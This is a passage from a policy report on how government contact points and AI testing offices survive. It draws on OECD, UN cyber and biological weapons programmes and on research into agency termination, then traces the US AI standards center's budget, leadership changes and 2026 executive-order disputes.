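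They closed 56 cases in 2025 and had accepted 30 of these for examination. What became of the accepted cases gives a fair picture of how much an office can achieve by persuasion:

- Seven ended in an agreement between the parties.
- Mediation took place in 40 per cent of accepted cases, up from 32 per cent in 2024, but only a quarter of the mediated cases led to agreement, down from 73 per cent in 2023.
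- Where there was no agreement, the company's refusal to take part was the reason in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent in 2023.
- In seven cases the office issued a finding, and each time it found that the company had not observed the Guidelines.
- The average case took about 29 months, against a guideline of 12 to 14.

Companies have thus become more willing to talk but less willing to settle. This may be because reluctant companies now take part for the sake of appearances, though there have been so few mediations that two or three cases could account for the change.

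The offices are weakest after a case ends. Sixteen cases that closed in 2024 included plans for a follow-up, but in 2025 the offices reported following up only six. In two of the six the company had carried out all the recommendations, in two it had carried out none, and in the other two the office drew no conclusion. Follow-up can still produce results. In 2022 the British office found that Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar producers, had failed to do proper checks when it readmitted a Thai company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The office contacted both sides again in September 2024. The two sides resumed talks the following January and later reached an agreement, almost six years after the original complaint.

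In 17 per cent of countries, the contact point tells the officials who decide on export credits, trade promotion or similar benefits how a company behaved in a case, so a refusal to cooperate can count against it. This is the closest the system comes to a penalty, and it requires no new law. An AI office without legal powers could do much the same by telling government buyers which developers had declined to be tested.

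Staffing varies more than anything else. The 52 offices have the equivalent of 93 full-time staff between them, up from 83 in 2024, and 20 of the offices have one post or less. Those with less than one post include the offices of rich countries such as Sweden, Finland, Spain and New Zealand, while Poland, Portugal and Croatia each have more than three. Staffing does not follow the number of complaints either. Sweden received about 4 per cent of all cases in the three years to 2025, while Croatia did not receive its first case until August 2025. The most likely explanation is that each government decides for itself how much its office matters, and the OECD can do little more than publish the result.

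Half the offices had staff join or leave in 2025, down from 65 per cent in 2023, and a quarter of all staff were new to the job. The average case runs for more than two years, so the official who opens a case may well leave before it ends.

The OECD's main remedy is peer review, in which officials from other countries' contact points examine how a contact point works and publish recommendations. Contact points could volunteer for these reviews between 2009 and 2024. A 2023 revision of the Guidelines made them compulsory. The OECD's *Modalities for Peer Reviews of National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2025) quotes the OECD Council's current decision, under which governments "shall undertake periodic peer reviews" of their contact points. Eight compulsory reviews began in 2025.

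In the first reviews, Denmark and Lithuania found the Dutch office trusted and effective but under pressure from a heavy caseload (OECD, *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective*, 2026). Mauritius and Sweden found that the Belgian office had a sound foundation but that too few people knew about it (OECD, *Belgium's NCP has a strong foundation but faces critical challenges*, 2026). The Dutch and Belgian governments have until December 2026 to report what they have done in response.

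Governments act on much of this advice. Eight offices reported in 2025 on 68 recommendations from reviews published a year earlier. They had carried out 36 in full and 25 in part, and had not acted on the other seven. The offices had most trouble with recommendations to change their structure or obtain more staff, which only their ministry or the finance ministry can approve.

Campaigners noticed the same pattern well before the reviews became compulsory. *Advancing and Strengthening the OECD National Contact Point Peer Review Process*, by Accountability Counsel, ICAR and the civil society network OECD Watch, found that governments had only partly implemented the recommendations and had favoured easy fixes, such as more publicity, over changes to structure or complaint handling. The OECD's own figures from 2025 largely support these findings.

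The structure of contact points matters to campaigners because many sit in ministries whose main job is to attract investment or promote exports. An official there may have to criticise a company that colleagues are courting. Governments have responded mainly by adding outsiders to the bodies that govern or advise contact points. All but eight contact points now include business, unions or civil society in these bodies, though business has a place in 43 and civil society groups in only 33. An advisory board can embarrass a ministry that suppresses a complaint, but it usually cannot overrule it.

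OECD Watch's more basic objection is to the voluntary approach itself. Its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) acknowledges that many complaints have changed business practices or contributed to a remedy, but says that performance is unequal across countries and that companies will not behave responsibly without binding regulation. The governments' side of the argument also has some force, because a procedure that is not a court can take up conduct in countries where a complainant would have little hope of a fair trial. The problems raised in 2025 arose in 56 countries, 24 of which do not adhere to the Guidelines. A binding law would give stronger remedies but would probably cover fewer cases.

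These offices may soon receive more complaints about AI companies. In 2025, the share of complaints concerning information and communication companies, a category that includes AI developers, was nearly double its historical level. In 2026, the OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI that complainants can cite. People harmed by a developer's product can already complain to a contact point, but it may never have tested a model, and the AI institute in the same country may have no complaints procedure.

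### The UN cyber directory

The United Nations runs a newer and much more limited arrangement, the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which lists officials a government can contact when a cyber incident threatens to cause a dispute with another state. A group of government experts proposed such a directory in 2015. A working group open to all UN members agreed to establish it in 2022 and settled its procedures in 2023, and it opened on 9 May 2024, according to Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*.

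Governments' caution caused the delay. Some, including the United States and China, had concerns including the budget, the UN's capacity, overlap with regional directories and the risk to national sovereignty. The chair got agreement by moving in small steps and keeping everything voluntary. Test messages and exercises had found little support as separate proposals, but most governments accepted them once they became ways of making an agreed directory work. Governments were also cautious about proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts, and the directory still lists only officials, so a government that needs to reach a software company during an incident has to find another way.

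A government joins by nominating a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Ninety-two states had joined by the opening day, and 116, about 60 per cent of the UN's members, had joined by February 2025. Growth then slowed, and in July 2025 a senior UN official still put the figure at more than 115, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025).

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which manages the directory, checks it with a ping test. Every six months, on an unannounced date, the office emails all registered contacts and asks them to confirm receipt within 48 hours. (Dominioni gives the limit as 24 hours.) If a contact doesn't answer, the office asks that country's UN mission for updated details. It does not publish the names of countries that fail the test.

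Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) transcribes a UN meeting at which an official from the office gave the results of the test of 10 December 2024. The directory then held 281 contacts from 112 states. Of these contacts, 179 (64 per cent) answered within 48 hours, 22 answered late and 67 did not answer. The transcript does not account for the other 13. Every contact answered in 46 states, some answered in another 46, and none answered in 20. The official apologised for running the test so close to Christmas.

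For a foreign ministry that needs someone in another capital to pick up a message, the most useful result is that at least one contact answered in 92 states, or 82 per cent of those listed. But that is less than half of the UN's 193 members. Christmas was a bad time for the test, but it probably made the test more realistic, because cyberattacks also happen then.

A ping test measures only whether someone reads the mailbox. A contact who replies at once may not know which agency runs the country's power grid, or may have no authority to tell a foreign government anything. To test more than that, the UN held a simulation in March 2025 that gave contacts three hours to exchange information about a fictional incident. It was held only in English, which the official attributed to logistical and financial constraints. In its final report in July 2025, the working group called for regular exercises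 and tests.

The directory now belongs to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which scheduled its first substantive meeting for July 2026, according to UNODA. The directory still has no agreed template for messages. The European Union supports it mainly for countries that lack a bilateral or regional channel, and wants it to complement existing channels, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. Given this modest role, the governments with the most cyber expertise will probably keep calling people they already know.

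### Biological weapons contacts

National focal points under the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, have had little money and little to do. The convention has no inspectors and no international organisation of its own. In 2006 its members agreed to set up a support unit in Geneva with three staff, and encouraged each government to name a national focal point. No standing fund paid for these focal points, and companies did not need a licence or permit from them.

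The one regular task of national contact points under the Biological Weapons Convention is to help prepare a yearly declaration on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Members agreed on these declarations in 1986 to build confidence in one another, but in most years since, fewer than half have sent one. If a government does not send one, its contact may have no work under the convention for a whole year. The contact can still be useful in a crisis if they are still in the job and remember that they have this duty.

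### What the differences rest on

The table sets out the four programmes by the features most likely to explain how their offices have fared.

| Programme | Duty to name an office | Outside money | Regular work | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone units | None, but a duty to license and report | Recurring grants for developing countries | Licences, customs data, yearly reports | Grant renewals, evaluations, a compliance committee |
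| OECD National Contact Points | Yes | None | Promotion and complaints, very unevenly spread | Peer reviews, compulsory since 2025 |
| UN cyber directory | None | Some training | Tests and exercises | Test messages every six months |
| Biological weapons contacts | None; members encourage it | Very little | One yearly declaration, which many skip | None |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of a legal duty to designate a contact point. All 52 governments that must have an OECD contact point have one, some of them after four decades, while about 40 per cent of UN members had not joined the voluntary cyber directory a year after it opened. More may yet join. But a legal duty ensures only that the office exists. Some prosperous governments give theirs less than one post, and three of the 52 still had no procedure for handling complaints in 2025.

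There is also fair evidence that outside review improves an office's procedures more than its staffing and independence. The evidence comes from dozens of recommendations across eight countries, and the OECD's figures agree with its critics' account. However, offices report on their own progress, and nobody has compared them with similar offices that were not reviewed.

The argument for outside money rests on one programme. Ozone units in developing countries have had grants, a legal duty to report and companies that need licences at the same time, so their history cannot show which of these kept them going. Industrialised countries run their ozone offices without grants, which suggests that money from abroad matters most where the government is poor. Sweden is not poor, so its contact point is short of staff for some other reason.

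The reason may be the kind of work these offices do. Importers must go to an ozone unit, and its government must answer to other states if the yearly figures are missing. If a National Contact Point does nothing for a year, complainants suffer, but the ministry may hardly notice. Regular work that others depend on therefore seems to protect an office best, but this conclusion rests on comparing a well-funded environmental treaty with a poorly funded arms control treaty, and the two differ in almost every other way too. A heavy workload alone does not protect an office, as the overloaded Dutch one shows. The US center's protection falls in between, because it has regular testing work but gets it only by voluntary agreement.

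## What research on government agencies says about survival

Four programmes are too few to show how often governments close an office, or why. Political scientists have studied both questions in much larger groups of agencies, nearly all of them American or British. Because most AI contact points are younger and smaller, the findings apply only loosely, but they give a rough idea of the risk of closure and test some common beliefs about it.

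### Kaufman's count and the termination hazard

Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. Kaufman (1976) tested this assumption in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* by tracing 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923. He found 148 still in place in 1973.

Researchers usually express the risk as a termination hazard, the chance that a body still in existence is abolished in a given year. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the share of bodies that survive for *t* years is:

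S(t) = exp(−ht)

The formula assumes that the same percentage of the remaining organisations disappears each year. Of Kaufman's 175 organisations, 148 survived the 50 years, so S(50) is 0.846. The natural logarithm of that is −0.168, and dividing 0.168 by 50 years gives a hazard of about 0.34 per cent a year. At that rate, 97 per cent of organisations survive their next ten years, and about half would still exist after two centuries.

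Small changes in the annual hazard of closure have a large effect on how many bodies survive a decade. At 5 per cent a year, 61 per cent survive for ten years, compared with only 37 per cent at 10 per cent a year.

Kaufman's figure understates the risk of closure for a new office. The organisations he studied had already survived until 1923, and many were long past their riskiest years. Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's method also missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

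### Later studies

Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to list 426 that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 per cent, although his article prints 62) no longer existed. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature such as a statutory basis multiplies the hazard, without assuming that the hazard stays constant with age.

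In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) examined how an agency's risk of closure changes with age. They argued that politicians learn about a new agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for this evidence. The risk should therefore start low, rise as the evidence accumulates, and fall once the agencies that disappointed their creators have been closed. An older theory, by contrast, held that the risk is highest at birth and falls each year as the agency gains supporters.

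The article tested whether an agency's risk of being ended rises and then falls with age, using a trimmed version of Lewis's data with 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The risk did rise and then fall, but the timing is uncertain. The article's abstract puts the peak at five years, while its conclusion puts it at twelve. In the model that assumes least about the shape of the curve, the difference between the first year and the fifth only just reaches significance at the 10 per cent level. The later decline is better supported. If AI offices follow the same pattern, most are entering their riskiest years now.

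In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) studied a smaller and more uniform group, the 63 federal bodies created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. One president and a friendly Congress set them all up during the same economic crisis, so differences in their design should be easier to see. Sixteen still existed in 2007, but 54 per cent of the 63 lasted no more than 12 years.

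These New Deal bodies also show where the simple formula is inaccurate. They had 47 deaths over 1,854 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), an average hazard of 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, 78 per cent would have survived for ten years, but only slightly more than half did. An average over a long period understates the risk to a young office because the agencies that survive to old age add many years without a death.

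The largest of these studies, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016), followed 723 British arm's-length bodies, which do public work at some distance from ministers, between 1985 and 2008. The bodies included regulators, grant-giving councils and many advisory committees. Of the 723, 420 ended, half of them after ten years or less.

Glor (2013) compared published death rates for businesses, charities and public bodies. US federal organisations had the highest, although Glor had expected it to be businesses.

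The table puts the studies on the same scale. The hazards are deaths divided by agency-years, except for Kaufman's organisations. The last column applies the constant-hazard formula, so its figures are for comparing the studies and are not observed outcomes.

| Study | Bodies | Ended | Average yearly hazard | Ten-year survival at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US organisations that existed in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | 0.34% | 97% |
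| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–97 | 251 by 1997 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 agencies from the same data | 227 by 1997 | 3.7% | 69% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US bodies created 1933–36 | 47 by 2007 | 2.5% | 78% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies | 420 by 2008 | 7.4% | 48% |

### Why the results differ

Much of the gap comes from which bodies each study counted. Kaufman studied established organisations in executive departments, many of them doing work that any government needs. The British list includes many small advisory committees, which are easy to close. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the *Manual*.

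The researchers also disagree about what counts as an agency's death. Lewis counts an agency as having survived if it only changes its name or moves whole into a larger organisation. He counts it as dead if its name, location and functions all change, even if some of the staff and work carry on elsewhere. Boin and colleagues count every merger or split as a death.

Greasley and Hanretty use the broadest definition of termination, which includes absorptions and reorganisations. They give the example of the Independent Television Commission, which licensed British commercial broadcasters until Ofcom, the communications regulator, replaced it and four other agencies in 2003. The law still required someone to regulate television, but broadcasters had to learn how a new organisation would behave. On this view, a reputation belongs to a named agency, and the government loses that reputation when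 it starts again under another name.

Whether an AI office counts as having survived can depend on the definition used. Under Lewis's rules, the US center has survived two name changes, while the British approach might count it as terminated. A developer will probably care more about whether it can still deal with the same people. But most AI institutes are too small, or too deep inside a larger body, to appear in any of these studies.

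None of the studies measures loss of function either. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead", but set such cases aside because they consider them rare and often followed by formal closure. They give no count to support this. Of the four tests of durability, the research covers existence but offers little evidence on tasks, means or influence.

A survival study would count Britain's Food Standards Agency as a survivor, even though it lost some of its responsibilities. After the 2010 election, ministers considered abolishing it. The government kept the agency but took away its work on labelling and on checking that food is what the label claims. When suppliers were later caught selling horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to these changes.

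### What raises or lowers the risk

American data provide strong evidence that agencies created by statute last longer. Lewis found that they faced about half the hazard of termination of those created by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis separated executive orders from departmental orders and found that, compared with agencies created by a president's executive order, those created by departmental order faced about two-thirds of the hazard and those created by statute about a third. The obvious explanation is that closing a statutory agency usually takes another vote in Congress.

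In the New Deal study, bodies created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other features. With only 63 bodies, their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large benefit. A more serious problem with all the American results is that Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has wide support, so some of the protection may come from the supporters rather than the law.

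A multi-member board or a position outside the normal hierarchy is supposed to shield an agency from political interference. Lewis's later work, as Boin and colleagues summarise it, found a lower risk of termination for agencies outside existing departments whose leaders serve fixed terms and cannot all come from one party. Among the New Deal bodies, however, having a board raised the risk of termination at first and lowered it only after about six and a half years. Independence from a parent organisation began to lower the risk after about five and a half years.

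A young agency may need a powerful patron more than it needs independence. New Deal bodies close to the president were safer than distant ones for roughly their first four years, which fits that explanation. But the result is fragile, because the pattern reversed when the researchers measured distance another way. In Britain, executive bodies and departments run without a minister faced just over half the hazard of advisory committees. They also tend to have more staff and money, so their size may have protected them as much as their legal form.

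A change of party affects agencies' survival very differently in the United States and Britain. In Lewis's main model, an American agency's hazard of termination rose by about 67 per cent when the president came from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The hazard more than tripled when control of both the presidency and Congress passed from one party to the other. Greasley and Hanretty found no such effect in Britain, which surprised them because a British government with a majority can abolish most bodies without another branch's consent. They suggest that parties may hold back for fear that their opponents will retaliate in office, or that agencies adjust enough to satisfy new ministers.

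A government can also close agencies that its own party created. Democratic presidents working with Democratic Congresses abolished 83 per cent of the New Deal bodies that ended. British ministers have tended to close executive agencies, which deliver services for ministries, when an earlier minister had created them. A reshuffle may therefore put an office at risk even if the same party stays in power.

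Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were safer when the federal deficit was large, though the finding weakened when they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year. A government short of cash may prefer not to close an agency, because closure means paying severance, moving the agency's duties elsewhere and often making concessions to its defenders. In Britain, high public debt lowered the risk for very young and older agencies but raised it for those in their third to seventh years. Several AI institutes are now in that age range.

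None of the studies measured whether an agency had defenders, because that would require a yearly record of interest groups' support for each agency. The British figures offer an indirect test. Regulators, whose closure might alarm investors, faced about half the hazard of closure that bodies representing consumers and other groups did. Bodies that supplied expertise, the closest match for an AI institute, faced a hazard about a quarter lower than those representative bodies, but that difference could be due to chance.

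Individual cases suggest that defenders help an agency survive, but that their support has limits. The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and a powerful farmers' federation opposed it. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it. Large food retailers had an interest in the Food Standards Agency being a credible regulator, but the agency still lost tasks, including labelling, on which it had argued against the retailers. An AI office that relies on developers to defend it may lose their support when it publishes a result they dislike.

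Boin and colleagues concluded that governments should design agencies to adapt, since no combination of features guarantees survival. That advice has become harder to defend since a later finding that, among 142 independent US agencies, those that changed themselves on their own initiative were more likely to end. But agencies already in trouble may be quicker to change themselves, so the changes may not have caused them to end.

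### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments and other papers on subjects from energy to national security. In its last year it had about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million, according to the American Institute of Physics.

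Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut government. Committee chairmen then left operating money for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) out of the 1996 budget for Congress, which provided only enough for an "orderly closure". Amo Houghton, a Republican who supported OTA and sat on its board, described the mood as "scorch and burn", according to AIP. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving largely symbolic, which is fair because OTA's budget was so small.

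Some critics also said OTA's reports took too long, leaned to one side or duplicated other agencies' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Carpenter and Lewis note that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care, which they considered outside its original charter. OTA's board had members from both parties and both chambers, but it could not replace the lost funding.

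The timing of OTA's closure fits Lewis's findings on party change, although OTA closed under a Democratic president, when divided government should have made closure harder. But OTA worked for Congress, and presidents rarely fight over Congress's own staff. The same package of proposed cuts would have abolished the Department of Commerce, which survived. A large department has employees, contractors and users across the country, while OTA's main users were the politicians who had just turned against it.

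Congress never repealed the Office of Technology Assessment's statute, which made the office simpler to revive. Congress could reopen it by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House of Representatives approved $6.0 million for the office, but the final budget provided nothing.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had taken over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated office with plans to expand from 49 analysts to 140. When the National Academy of Public Administration studied Congress's need for scientific advice, it did not evaluate reviving OTA because GAO was already building this capacity. Once another body has the staff and the task, supporters of reviving a dormant office have to justify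 duplicating that body's work.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was easier to stop because doing so didn't require a vote. President Biden ordered its creation in Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up under a general power to form advisory committees. Its members, who were government officials and private experts, were to investigate serious cyber incidents and publish lessons, much as accident investigators do after a plane crash, but they could not compel companies to give evidence.

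The board started work in 2022 and completed three reviews. In 2023 the department asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited power to demand evidence, but Congress did not pass the proposal. The board's best-known review, published in 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The board then began examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

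On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, which was in the middle of its Salt Typhoon inquiry. His memo did not abolish the board or revoke the executive order behind it, so the board kept its legal basis but had no members.

The board was vulnerable because the department appointed its members and could dismiss them all at once. Money had little to do with it, since the members served part-time alongside other jobs and the board cost almost nothing by federal standards. OTA's opponents, by contrast, had needed a budget bill, months of public argument and majorities in both chambers to defund it. Lewis's data would not include the board because he left out purely advisory bodies, whose members are among the easiest for a new administration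 to remove.

A statute with fixed terms might not have been enough to protect the inquiry. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, had such a statute, but the president removed three of its members that same month and left it without a quorum. Congress would probably also have had to fund a permanent staff and authorise them to finish an open inquiry while seats were empty.

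## The United States center from 2023 to 2026

The AI Safety Institute, like the Cyber Safety Review Board, grew out of an executive order signed by President Biden and had no statute of its own. On 20 January 2025 the board lost its members, and President Trump revoked the order on AI that the institute had helped to carry out. The institute could easily have closed, but it stayed open and was still operating in November 2026, under its third name. A study like Lewis's would count it as a survivor, but it has done less well on the other tests of durability, especially since the spring of 2026.

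### Founding and the first change of name

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. In March it received its first budget, which was $10 million according to the EA Crux Project, an online reference site. By the end of 2024, more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, and the institute had signed its first two testing agreements. It had also published results, with its British counterpart, from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

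When President Trump revoked the Biden order, the institute lost its presidential backing, but the Commerce Secretary could keep it running on his own authority. It continued on that basis for more than four months, until Secretary Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose aims stressed national security and competition over safety. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the survival of the core mission reflected support from both parties, industry groups and the public. The group campaigns for AI safeguards and so has reason to stress continuity, but later evidence supports its claim that the core mission survived. In summer 2026, two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that the center's testing and research had continued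 as they had under President Biden.

Support from AI companies probably helped. The companies could use the institute's tests to improve their products, and the institute had never published anything as damaging to a company as the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft.

According to NIST, the center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI models during procurement. This could give the center some influence, because developers that want to sell to the government have a commercial reason to care about the results.

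### The budget

Published figures for the center's budget differ. The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly pays for computer upgrades across the government. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also gives an operating budget of $15 million.

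The higher figure better shows what the center can do this year, but the lower one matters more for its durability, because the loan runs out after two years and agencies normally have to repay such loans. The regular allocation is the same as the institute's first budget in 2024, so inflation has reduced its value while the models have become more capable and more expensive to test.

The Associated Press reported that the center receives about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer wrote that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding. The two accounts differ mainly on whether to count the American loan. They roughly agree on the British budget: eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million. Transformer also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

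The Institute for Progress estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work on readiness for advanced AI assigned to it in the president's AI Action Plan. The think tank wants Congress to spend more on the center, so its estimate deserves some caution. But the figure is close to what Britain already spends, and Britain has far fewer frontier developers.

### Directors and a missing web page

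In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. The Associated Press called this a firing, while Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the White House had asked him to resign. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His time at Anthropic was a reasonable objection to appointing him, since the center tests the models of Anthropic and its competitors, but the White House could have raised it before he started.

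Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after a few months, around July. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director, according to the Associated Press. NIST lists Arvind Raman as its director.

An acting director who also runs a large agency has limited time to recruit staff, argue for funding or negotiate with developers. The Associated Press reported that the center had also lost staff. But it kept some unusually strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who was its head of AI safety in the summer and had earlier led alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

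The arrangement has one possible advantage. NIST's director is an under secretary of commerce, and officials designing the government's cyber tests of AI models must consult the Commerce Secretary through him. While he also runs the center, its findings have a direct route into those discussions that the center's next permanent director may not have.

A few weeks after Burns left, the announcement of the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. It was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, six days after publication, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News. The Hindustan Times later reported that White House officials had told the center to take it down while they completed an executive order. The center kept its testing work but could no longer decide when to tell the public about it.

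### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its rules for frontier models concern only their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests to measure this ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order's wording leaves some doubt about who makes the final decision on the threshold. In the text the White House published, the three agencies are to "determine the threshold", but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. On one reading, the agencies set the threshold together and the director only decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving him both decisions, and objects.

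Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They include operators of critical infrastructure, and they get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Some officials thought the order had directed a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times. They were upset with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had pushed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for model evaluations to give more weight to security. OpenAI told the administration that the center's powers were worth preserving. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could delay new products. The White House said many agencies were working closely together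 on the president's AI agenda.

A national security memorandum signed on 5 June took this shift further. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The work could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA is to do this work through its AI Security Center. The memorandum's section on AI threats leaves out the Commerce Department's center, the Hindustan Times reported.

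The NSA is worth involving because its staff include some of the government's best hackers, and they can compare a model's discoveries with software flaws that only the NSA knows about. A civilian office that runs unclassified tests could not easily do the same. But the NSA also uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments, so it may not always want developers to know which flaws their models can find.

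The Federation of American Scientists suggested several outside assessors as a check on the NSA, including MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These are federally funded research centres whose agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

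The proposed assessors would be independent of the companies but less clearly independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, and one suggested assessor, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, has long worked for the NSA. An outside assessor could catch technical mistakes, but it would have little incentive to challenge an important customer over where to set the threshold.

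The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The order contains no such criteria, so a bank or power company that doesn't get early access cannot tell why. This idea would be easier to adopt than the Federation's other one, because the criteria would not reveal the secret tests. It would also give NIST a task in the new system that other agencies and companies depend on.

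The agencies that gained work from the order have to carry it out with existing appropriations, and the Treasury had made no specific request for the order's clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, the Congressional Research Service noted. The work could therefore return to the center if those agencies cannot staff it. So far, though, the center has kept its formal tasks while other agencies have taken over the most important decision that its cyber tests might have informed.

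### What stopped appearing

The Hindustan Times reported that about a week after the order, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The center had received this instruction by 10 June, when Hsiao covered it.

Five weeks later NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. The document is dated 8 July and came out on 17 July, according to NIST. In late November it was still the model assessment featured on NIST's page for the center. The center had also published an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it carried out in April, before the halt.

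The halt therefore had at least one exception. A report on a Chinese model fits the center's task of comparing American and foreign systems and does not expose an American company's secrets. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes American models only as points of comparison. The exception may have been a deliberate policy, or officials may have approved a single report on a model that was attracting attention.

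Guidance also continued to appear, including the October practices on AI incidents and the November draft on evaluation methods. These documents help companies and other testers, but the public can't learn from them what a particular model can do, as it could from the missing assessments of American models.

Officials had presented the halt as temporary. They finished the testing framework within days of the order's 60-day deadline of 1 August. By then, their stated reason for the halt largely no longer applied. Yet the Associated Press reported that in August Congress began asking why the center's reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had stopped.

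The framework that replaced some of the center's public work remained secret too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later refused to release key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since developers could train their models to pass a published cyber benchmark. But officials could describe who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a company can apply, none of which would reveal test questions.

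### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The administration's most forceful action against a developer also came in June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, said the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, after which Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) called the restriction a ban on global access and implied a date of 12 June. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that cannot check every user's citizenship may have to shut down a public service.

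The Commerce Department, the center's parent, formally made this decision, but Transformer reported that it came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Even Commerce Secretary Lutnick appears to have had less influence than some of the others.

The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in on the first White House discussions, and none of them was from the center. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer found that the center had also played only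 a peripheral part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Transformer was arguing for a stronger center, and much of its account depends on unnamed sources. There is also nothing wrong with elected leaders and their advisers making the final decision after technical staff have given them the facts. The test of influence is whether a different result from the center would have led to a different decision, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would have.

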